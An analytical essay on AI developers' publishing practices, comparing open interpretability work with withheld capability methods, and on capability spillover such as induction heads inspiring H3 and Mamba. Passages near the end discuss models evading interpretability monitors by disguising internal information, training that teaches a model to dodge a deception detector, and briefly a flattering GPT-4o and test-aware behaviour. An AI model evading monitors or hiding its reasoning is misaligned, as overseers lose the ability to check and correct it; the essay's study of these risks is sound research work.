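AI developers usually explain their interpretability methods well enough for others to rebuild them, but withhold the details of how they made their best models more capable. Competition seems to explain most of the difference. Safety concerns explain some of it, and the two motives would often lead a company to the same decision. The contrast is weakest among developers of open-weight models, some of whom publish their capability methods in detail.

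A capability result is a finding about how to make models perform better or cheaper to train, such as an improved training procedure. This excludes benchmark scores, which companies readily publish, often on the day they release a model, because high scores attract customers.

### How capability publication narrowed

In 2018 OpenAI still published most of its research. In its charter that year, it predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter didn't mention competition as a reason to publish less.

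The first well-known test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because it was worried about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version and a paper describing the design, but not the training data or training code. It then released larger versions in stages. By August it had reached 774 million parameters and planned to release the full 1.5-billion-parameter model within a few months, unless its research partners or signs of misuse changed its mind. It released the full model that November. Altman returned to the episode in *Our principles* (2026). According to The Decoder, he now considers the fears overblown, though they led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing models step by step.

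When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it sold access to the model and published a report on its abilities, limits and safety testing. But as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out, the report left out the architecture, the number of parameters, the hardware, the amount of computation, how OpenAI built the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it published how the model worked but withheld the full version. In 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing how the model was built. Withholding a model makes it harder to misuse, but keeping the method secret does little to stop customers from misusing a model already on sale. Keeping the method secret may slow down other companies, including careless ones, that want to build something similar, and it also protects the developer's lead.

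Google DeepMind tightened its rules later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and that researchers often had to convince several members of staff to let them publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, a competitor, built its GPT models on it.

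Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the restrictions were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Former researchers also described caution about papers that might make Gemini look worse than rival models, and *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that this caution covered Gemini's safety as well as its abilities. An embargo meant to protect the company's edge could hold back an unflattering safety paper as easily as a paper on a new training method.

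A six-month embargo delays papers but reduces the number published only in its first year. A team that steadily finishes 100 papers a year would publish about 50 in that first year and 100 every year after. Stricter approval could reduce the number permanently, but the public reports don't include how many papers DeepMind has rejected.

### What developers disclose about their models now

The most systematic measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that university researchers have published since 2023. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models, such as whether the company says how much computation the final training run used and whether it describes the architecture in detail. That edition was still the latest in October 2026, when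 the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to about 41, from 58 in 2024. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. OpenAI and Google were among six companies that scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size. Anthropic did somewhat better than OpenAI, disclosing almost everything OpenAI did and more. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

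The fall was probably smaller than it looks, because the 2025 edition introduced new questions, made some old ones harder and added companies that scored badly. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the team had to compile Anthropic's information itself. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

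*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies the same 24 questions to every model, which avoids the problem of changing questions. It covers 41 model releases from 17 families, all at least open-weight, and uses documents available up to late August 2026. A language model scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every answer. From one release to the next in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

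The 11 declines among the 17 score changes are weak evidence of a general decline. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 would have gone down about one time in six. The low scores are more striking. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 out of 24, and none came with its training code.

Developers release even less with closed models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the notable models Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025 were most often released through an API, without the weights. Only a few developers published their training code.

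Neither the transparency index nor the audit by Islam and Zaman covers what companies publish about interpretability. Without a comparable score for interpretability, a comparison has to rely on examples.

### The two kinds of work compared

| | Interpretability | Capability results |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Anthropic's Jacobian lens paper: the formula, the prompts and the results on Claude | OpenAI's GPT-4 report: test results, but not the model's size or training method |
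| How soon | Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*: early results, while the work is still going on | Google DeepMind: after six months, for "strategic" papers on generative AI |
| Who must approve | Anthropic: researchers are "generally very free to publish", according to one of them | Google DeepMind: often several members of staff, whom the researchers have to convince |
| Whether code and tools follow | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2: trained SAEs and transcoders for ten Gemma models | Google DeepMind's Gemma: the weights, but not the training code |
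| Reason given for withholding | OpenAI: much of its safety work was too short or informal for the company's main site | OpenAI, on GPT-4: competition and safety |

The row on code and tools is the fairest comparison, because it concerns one company and one family of models. Google DeepMind used a lot of computation to build tools for studying Gemma and released them for free. It gives much less help to anyone who wants to train a model like Gemma from scratch. On Islam and Zaman's 24 questions, the three Gemma releases scored 5, 5 and 4.

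The row on approval has the weakest evidence, because each cell depends on what a few employees told a reporter or a blogger. The Anthropic researcher was also talking about safety research in general. Nobody outside Google DeepMind knows whether its interpretability papers go through the same vetting as its other work. Its interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2 eight months after the Financial Times article, so the rules haven't stopped the team from publishing, but they could have delayed or blocked other papers.

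Interpretability papers and capability results on closed models both tell readers something about what a model does, while the company keeps the model. A company that publishes an interpretability paper on a closed model still withholds the weights, and Anthropic withholds the architecture too. The main difference is that the interpretability paper also explains the method.

### How many papers companies publish

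In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv, and assigned each paper to one category based on its title and abstract. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers. Only research on human feedback had more, with 31.

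Most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues counted came from Anthropic. They attribute 12 of 17 to the company, which doesn't match their total of 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, because they had corrected an error in their code that left out some papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's interest in the subject could reflect its own values and history more than incentives that all AI companies share.

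No comparable count covers capability results, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted generative AI papers of every kind from January 2020 to March 2025. It credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) published 969 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta 64, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic include research posts from their websites. Meta's figure is probably too low because the team didn't search its website.

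Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI together published about 0.6 interpretability papers a month and about 17 generative AI papers a month, so interpretability made up roughly one paper in 30. The share was at least a fifth at Anthropic and around 1% at DeepMind and OpenAI combined. These shares are rough because the two counts use different methods.

Companies publish a lot of research besides interpretability. Safety and reliability accounted for only 16% of the corporate papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, and the rest included applications and theory as well as capability results. Companies are most secretive about how they build their most capable models, and they can publish hundreds of papers without revealing those methods.

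Strauss and colleagues also found signs that all the institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They mention competition and DeepMind's change from a research laboratory to a product developer as possible causes. Across AI papers more broadly, industry involvement peaked earlier. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share funded by industry rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and has since fallen by about a seventh.

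Interpretability's share of safety research has also fallen, though we can infer little about companies from this. In a field-wide sample, *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that papers on understanding models, including interpretability, made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. The 2020 percentages would fit a sample of only 34 papers, so that year's share may be unreliable. Research on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and safeguards grew quickly once companies began selling chatbots, so the number of interpretability papers could have risen while their share fell.

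### Developers that publish capability methods

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, is the clearest exception to the general rule. Its January 2025 paper on the R1 model describes how it taught a language model to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. Simple rules check each answer and give it a reward $r_i$, and DeepSeek then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

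$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four answers are right, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. An older approach trains a second large network to estimate how well the model should be doing, and DeepSeek's method saves the compute that would take.

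DeepSeek published a capability result that competitors could use straight away, and explained it about as fully as Anthropic explained the Jacobian lens.

Yet DeepSeek does badly on both transparency measures. It scored 32 out of 100 on the index. In the audit by Islam and Zaman, three DeepSeek releases each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. The audit covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Of its 24 questions, 15 concern the training data and only three concern methods, so DeepSeek can explain an algorithm completely and still score badly if it doesn't reveal what text it used.

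Other open-weight developers follow a similar pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Part of the reason may be that anyone who downloads a model can work out its architecture, so a developer gains little by hiding it, but they can learn much less about the training data from the weights.

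A few developers go much further. Islam and Zaman classify 14 releases as open-source or reproducible, including the OLMo series from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. All 14 include training code and enough information about the data for others to replicate it. They scored between 14 and 18, while no open-weight release scored above 10. This gap is partly true by definition, because Islam and Zaman used access to code and data to sort the models into groups. Still, these releases show that a developer that doesn't depend on selling access to a capable model can publish nearly everything about it.

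### Anthropic's figures on training compute

Anthropic doesn't generally publish capability research, but on 4 December 2026 it disclosed information about training compute that many companies keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable available, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in capabilities.

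Rivals learn from the post that they could match some of the best models without an enormous training run, and policymakers learn that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. That matters for laws such as California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the post gives an upper limit for most of the models rather than a figure for each one, and it doesn't explain the algorithms.

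If Kaplan is right about algorithms, companies have a strong reason to keep them secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, six months of progress is worth a factor of

$$6^{0.5} \approx 2.4$$

A company that kept all of that progress to itself for six months could train an equally good model with less than half as much computation as its rivals. No company makes all the progress, and rivals rediscover some of it, so the real advantage of a six-month embargo must be smaller. It could still be worth a lot to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

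An interpretability method rarely offers the kind of advantage that a capability result can, although some findings may also help improve capabilities. Delaney and colleagues call interpretability research "relatively unproblematic to publish", and contrast it with research on defending models against attack, which could teach attackers how to get past the defences.

### When the finding itself is dangerous

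Two decisions about cryptography in late 2026 show a company applying different rules to similar research. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack, which needs a quantum computer, doesn't break the US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

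Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use today, but they told the US government about them instead of publishing them. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

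To misuse an ordinary capability result, such as a better training method, someone would first have to train a model with it, which takes data, skill and a lot of computing power. But someone who read about a weakness in current encryption might be able to exploit it directly, while banks and governments could need years to replace their systems. An interpretability paper that shows Claude thinking of a spider doesn't give an attacker that kind of weakness to exploit.

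Anthropic's decisions to publish the lattice attack and withhold the others are the best evidence that safety can determine what a company publishes. It made these decisions in the same week, about research on the same subject. Publishing a weakness in widely used encryption would have brought the company enormous attention, so it is hard to see a commercial reason for treating the attacks differently. Government pressure may also have mattered. If so, a paper can now need approval from people outside the company as well as inside it.

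Secrecy of this kind probably can't last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month that such findings should be disclosed carefully but that the research shouldn't be slowed, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The same applies to training methods, so a company that withholds one gains time only until someone else finds it.

### Safety, commercial value or habit?

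Anthropic says it withholds capability research to avoid speeding up the field. That may well be its real reason, but a company that cared only about profit would withhold the same research. To tell these motives apart, outsiders have to check whether Anthropic discloses information that is awkward or expensive for it to reveal but wouldn't help anyone build a dangerous model.

The transparency index covers several things of this kind, including how companies pay the people who produce training data, where those people live, what protections they have, and which data sources a company licenses and on what terms. Disclosing this would do very little to speed up AI progress, yet data acquisition is one of the areas where companies tend to score worst. Legal risk is a more likely explanation than safety, at least for the sources of data. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion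 to settle a single lawsuit over its training data. Google DeepMind's reported caution about papers that make Gemini look bad doesn't fit a safety motive either.

Commercial interests can also favour openness. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the rest for openness about how they build their models. IBM, one of the four, scored 95 overall. Business customers may demand information about how a model was built before they sign. These companies also have less to keep secret, since none of them makes the most capable models.

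Evidence from conference papers is also consistent with the commercial explanation, but doesn't settle the question. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined empirical papers from five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share with an industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, but the industry papers that still appear are more thoroughly documented than earlier ones. As one possible explanation, the paper suggests that companies now publish code and data mainly when these no longer give them a competitive edge. However, a company that worried only about speeding up the field would also feel free to publish methods that everyone already had.

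Habit has some influence on what companies publish, particularly in interpretability. Anthropic's team still publishes in much the same style as Distill, and researchers who come from universities are used to publishing. But habit hasn't kept companies open about their models. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Within five years, OpenAI went from publishing most of its research to withholding basic facts about GPT-4.

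Interpretability is becoming more valuable, as OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire suggests. If the commercial explanation is right and companies publish their methods mainly because they lose little by it, they should start to withhold the ones that improve their products. An early sign that outsiders could look for would be an interpretability paper that, like the GPT-4 report, presents a tool's impressive results without explaining how the tool works.

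## Can publishing interpretability research do harm?

Publishing interpretability research can do harm, but the harm so far seems small. Published findings about how language models continue repeated patterns helped inspire a cheaper type of model that several developers now release, though its designers also drew on many other ideas. There is less evidence that publication weakens safeguards or teaches models to evade monitoring. Most ways of limiting publication would also make the research harder to check, and some would do little to prevent the harm.

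### Why understanding might be dangerous

Understanding a system usually makes it easier to fix, but it can also help people make the system more powerful. When safety research unintentionally helps people build more capable models, this is called capability spillover.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, describes several ways such research could help make AI more capable. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also improve its performance. A finding might give someone else an idea for a better design. Developers might also use interpretability tools to find faults sooner, and so need less trial and error. In early 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where making a network easier to understand had improved its performance, and two where a finding had inspired a better design. Developers have since used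 interpretability tools to find faults in at least one case, when Anthropic traced Claude's unwanted Russian replies to bad training examples. This probably made Claude a better product.

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed judging each interpretability result by how much it would help safety compared with capabilities, because they didn't think one rule could cover them all. A fundamental insight into how networks work is the riskiest kind of result, because it can lead to new designs or training methods. A technique for detecting something in a model's activations is less risky, and another example of a known type of circuit is hardly risky. They advised showing risky results to a few trusted people first, since nobody can reliably unpublish something. They also warned that a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that a more important one will be harmless, because a few findings have most of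 the impact.

The test is sensible but hard to apply in time. One commenter expected that people would often not learn which use a finding helped most until years after it was published.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, made a broader argument the same year. He supported interpretability research and didn't think it was close to producing dangerous insights. But if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected them to find ways to make models much more capable first. They would then have to stop publishing. He wanted them to prepare by forming a network across organisations, whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also considered it much more important to keep ordinary capability research private.

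### Replies from people who wanted to publish

Some commenters thought the benefits of publishing were much larger than the risks. One pointed out that very few people worked on interpretability compared with capabilities, so a published finding would speed up interpretability proportionally much more.

The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion, because if many more capability researchers than safety researchers read a paper, a capability researcher may be the first to find a use for it. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a September 2023 post about a possible example of spillover, made a similar argument and added that safety is the harder problem. Which side is right depends on how useful a typical finding is to each group, and nobody in the debate had measured that.

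Another reply was that software tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. In a quotation posted in the discussion, the blogger 1a3orn argued that secrecy seems to do little harm only to people who expect one big insight to solve interpretability. If progress depends on good shared software, secrecy greatly hinders it. 1a3orn imagined that after five years, public tools might have put capabilities six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, but still preferred that world because everyone could look inside their models.

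In that example, the tools would make up for the lost six months if they made safety research 10% faster, because researchers would then do five and a half years' work in five. That seems achievable. But the six months was only an illustration. If spillover advanced capabilities by two years, safety research would have to be 40% faster.

A third argument was that people rarely improve performance by accident. Many researchers are already trying to get more out of the training process and find it difficult, so someone working on something else probably won't manage it. A critic answered that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to make weapons.

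Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, who contributed opinions to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, thought the choice of research topic mattered more than the decision to publish. They argued that if publishing a result would do harm, it is often better to work on something else. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and was concerned that new researchers were wasting effort worrying that their first project might be dangerous.

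### If it's safe to publish, is it any use?

Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor, accepted that interpretability had not yet improved capabilities much, but thought this was only because it was so bad. To make a model safe, Bushnaq guessed, people might have to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Anyone who could do that could probably also build much stronger models. A commenter on the post concluded that tools too weak to help capabilities are probably also too weak to help safety, and compared neural networks to quantum mechanics, where the same theory applies to both reactors and bombs.

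*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay from August 2023, argues that a readable program equivalent to GPT-4 would be too dangerous to have, because people could improve it in many ways. It also argues that existing interpretability methods are worse than the alternatives for most practical purposes.

The dilemma assumes that a finding's usefulness, both for safety and for building stronger models, depends only on how much understanding it provides. That is doubtful because some safety questions are narrow. Without understanding most of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic could partly answer whether the model behaved well only because it noticed it was being tested, and it is hard to see how a rival could use that answer to train a stronger model. Casper also noted that making networks more interpretable often makes them perform worse. OpenAI's sparse models, which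 are far less efficient than ordinary ones, are an extreme case.

Even weak interpretability can help capabilities, and may do so before it helps safety. The findings about repeated patterns, described below, helped people design new models when interpretability had done almost nothing for safety.

The dilemma is more convincing for the field's most ambitious goal, a complete explanation of a model, because that explanation would have to include whatever makes the model capable. For partial explanations, the amount of spillover seems to depend on what researchers study as well as how much they understand. For this reason, one commenter on the 2023 case study recommended studying models' values instead of their general workings. Another replied that broad research is more likely to reveal problems that nobody knew to look for.

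### From induction heads to Mamba

The best-documented example of spillover began with research on induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and the model later reads "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. In March 2022, Anthropic published a paper arguing that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

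Attention is expensive because the model compares each token with every earlier one. If the text is twice as long, this takes about four times as much work. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it as it reads:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the summary, $y_i$ is the output, and $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are weights. These models process long texts efficiently, but in 2022 they were much worse than transformers at language.

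Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the induction-head research to investigate why. They gave small models sequences in which a special symbol appeared twice, and the model had to repeat whatever had followed the symbol the first time. A model with attention was right every time. Two existing state space designs were right 35.6% and 6.8% of the time, where chance was 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs were bad at recalling earlier tokens and at comparing tokens with each other, and they built a layer called H3 to do both:

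$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three transformed copies of the input, and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. Suppose the input is "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and the right answer is 2, because 2 followed the first "a". The "shift" part stores the last few tokens, so when the model reaches "2", it can detect that "a" came just before. The inner multiplication then passes "2" into the longer memory of the "diagonal" part, and the outer multiplication retrieves it when "a" appears again. H3 solved the induction task perfectly.

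It also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The better of the two older designs scored 24.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. H3 scored 21.0, closing most of the gap between them.

However, when Fu and colleagues replaced two of the layers with attention, H3 improved to 19.6 and the older design to 19.8, and both beat the transformer. In these mixed models, the new layer was only 0.2 points better than the older one. This matters because most large models now in use are also mixtures.

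A year later, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let some of the weights in a state space model depend on the current token, so that the model could selectively keep or discard information. They say their design builds on intuition from two artificial tasks, one of which was the induction-head task. Their largest language model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), this approach replaced H3's fixed construction. The layer inspired by induction heads was therefore out of date within a year, but Mamba still drew on the diagnosis behind it.

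It is no longer safe to argue that none of this will matter, as many people thought in 2023. At the time, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art, and a commenter knew of no improvement inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that mixes Mamba and attention layers, matches the accuracy of other leading open models and generates text about five times as fast. Mamba layers are also central to a later model in the series, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that an attention layer needs more memory as the text gets longer, while a Mamba-2 layer always needs the same amount. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that many other recent open-weight models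 use similar mixtures, mainly to save computation.

### How much credit does publication deserve?

Anthropic's paper deserves only a small part of the credit for these models. Nvidia's fivefold speed-up also depends on other techniques, such as using only a tenth of the model's parameters for each token. H3 took its multiplications from an earlier alternative to attention, and Mamba's method resembles the gates in much older networks. Fu and colleagues also used a second memory test, associative recall, which existed before anyone had described induction heads. The older designs showed the same weakness on that test, though less clearly, scoring 86% and 78%.

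Someone would therefore probably have fixed the weakness anyway, perhaps months later. This is a guess, since nobody can check what would have happened without the paper. In a discussion of *a rocket interpretability analogy*, one commenter doubted that anyone had used interpretability to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities", meaning one that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Mamba's success makes it harder to deny that interpretability has made a major contribution, but we still don't know whether that contribution was counterfactual.

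Publication did matter. Fu and colleagues were at universities, so they probably would not have seen the research if Anthropic had shared it only with other AI companies.

Other examples are similarly mixed. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts defends the field against the charge that it is useless. He lists several improvements that came from analysing models, including H3 and better designs for image models, but he counts informal analysis of a model's internals as interpretability. The list would be shorter under a narrower definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, finds that interpretability has historically had little effect on capabilities, but names exceptions, such as efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens.

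One of Potts's examples is the study of attention sinks. Transformers often direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and several groups published research on why. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a gate to the output of attention improves training and removes the sinks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models now use this kind of gate (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). But the researchers tried many versions of the gate and attribute the gains mainly to effects other than removing the sinks. They might have found the improvement by trial and error and needed the earlier research only to explain it.

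DeepSeek's work on memory raises the same question. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reproduces a published interpretability result about how a model recognises "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the internal state represents only Wales, the country, and the model needs several more layers to put together the full name. DeepSeek argues that a model wastes layers on this and could look up common phrases in a table instead. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model, uses this design in two layers. DeepSeek presents the Diana example when analysing why the table helps, so the example may have prompted the design or only justified it afterwards.

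Researchers have also tried to use interpretability to choose training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that a small share of training examples has an outsized influence on the formation of induction heads, and suggests that this knowledge could help optimise training. Sabry and Belz tested the idea more directly in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025). They mixed short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters, while keeping the total computation the same. The induction heads became more active, but the models didn't consistently improve. On standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model trained with added sequences averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the one trained only on natural text. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, natural text alone worked best.

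Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads from each layer. This hurt the models trained on natural text the most, which suggests that they relied more on those heads. Researchers can evidently make a useful component more active without making the model use it more. The experiment covered only small models and one kind of added data, so the idea might still work elsewhere, but the result is good evidence that knowing about a mechanism doesn't automatically let researchers improve a model.

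Potts also thinks that, as of August 2025, interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer. Potts gives the example of an extremely flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI discovered and fixed without, as far as the public knows, using interpretability. Anthropic has since used interpretability in several safety investigations, so the contrast is probably weaker now. Still, people who favor publishing because they think it helps safety more than capabilities can't yet point to a safety benefit as easy to trace as the path from induction heads to H3.

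### Safeguards and training text

Interpretability findings could also help people weaken the safeguards in open-weight models, a risk that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) and other surveys mention. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers work with a model's developer to fix a problem before publishing the details. This is good advice for closed models, but it helps less with open-weight ones because a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. Barez and colleagues don't think the risk justifies restricting interpretability research itself, partly because openness lets others discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

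Publishing interpretability research may also teach models how people monitor them. Papers and forum posts can end up in a model's training text, and a model with internet access can read them while it works. Hobbhahn and Chan described this as a minor risk in 2023, and doubted that any filter could keep out every relevant document. Barez and colleagues warn that a capable enough model might learn to spread information across its components, or disguise it in other ways, so that the published methods no longer find it. Models could then learn to hide information from improved methods too, with no clear end to the cycle.

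To evade a monitor in this way, a model would have to have information about what the monitor detects and be able to change its own activations. Nobody has shown a model doing this using information from a published paper. But models have some control over their internal states. In Anthropic's Jacobian lens experiments, Claude could activate representations of citrus fruits on request while copying an unrelated sentence. This falls far short of hiding a plan, but it makes the concern harder to dismiss.

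Developers who train a model until a published deception detector stops going off may teach the model to avoid the detector instead of to be honest. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking the answers to a test, and suggest keeping some safety tests in reserve. A company can make the same mistake with a detector it developed privately, so secrecy alone wouldn't prevent it.

### What partial release would cost

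Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 list of open problems includes how to publish results with the least risk of misuse. Hobbhahn and Chan had earlier suggested a scale of options that runs from a private document to a forum post, an arXiv paper and finally a conference. A forum post offers little protection now that search engines and language models can find it, and even in 2023 a popular post could spread widely. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of Nanda's work on how small networks learn, which spread among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

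The simplest option is to delay publication. H3 appeared about nine months after Anthropic's paper on induction heads. If Anthropic had waited six months to publish, H3 might have appeared up to six months later. But a delay also postpones corrections. Outsiders tested OpenAI's neuron explanations and Anthropic's circuit tracing within about four months of publication. If the companies had published six months later, they could have spent those months relying on methods that no outsider had been able to check for faults. A short delay makes most sense when someone has a specific problem to fix, such as a weakness in a safeguard.

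Sharing within a trusted group, as Soares proposed, would keep more of the benefits, because members could still build on each other's work and repeat experiments. But it is hard to decide whom to trust. Stanford researchers helped create H3, and other Stanford researchers showed that OpenAI's neuron explanations were often wrong. A group that excluded academics because some of them work on capabilities might have lost some of its best critics. Potts, for instance, worked on both the neuron test and *AxBench*, but he wants interpretability to produce more improvements to models and to depend less on AI safety. He might not be willing to join a network whose members promise not to advance capabilities.

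Private sharing also does not stop a developer from using its own findings. In the 2023 debate, one commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability researchers were under pressure to help with the company's capability work, while others thought they chose their research freely. If the first commenter was right, secrecy would let Anthropic keep the capability gains while preventing everyone else from checking the findings. A company might also want this outcome for commercial reasons, so outsiders should be cautious when a developer says that safety requires keeping an interpretability method secret.

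Withholding details about induction heads would have achieved very little. Fu and colleagues needed the idea and a simple task that tested it, and could have got both from a paper without the code, weights or data that outsiders need to rerun an experiment. For this kind of spillover, publishing without those details may therefore be the worst compromise, because it still spreads the useful idea and makes the evidence harder to check.

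Details matter more for tests. A developer could publish how a monitor works and how often it makes mistakes, but withhold the exact prompts it uses to test a model. Readers then couldn't repeat the test, and would have to trust the developer's figures or an outside evaluator who had seen the prompts. It might be better for the evaluator to write new prompts, run the test, and publish the prompts once the developer has stopped using them. Future models might still be trained on those prompts, but the model under test couldn't have learned the answers in advance.
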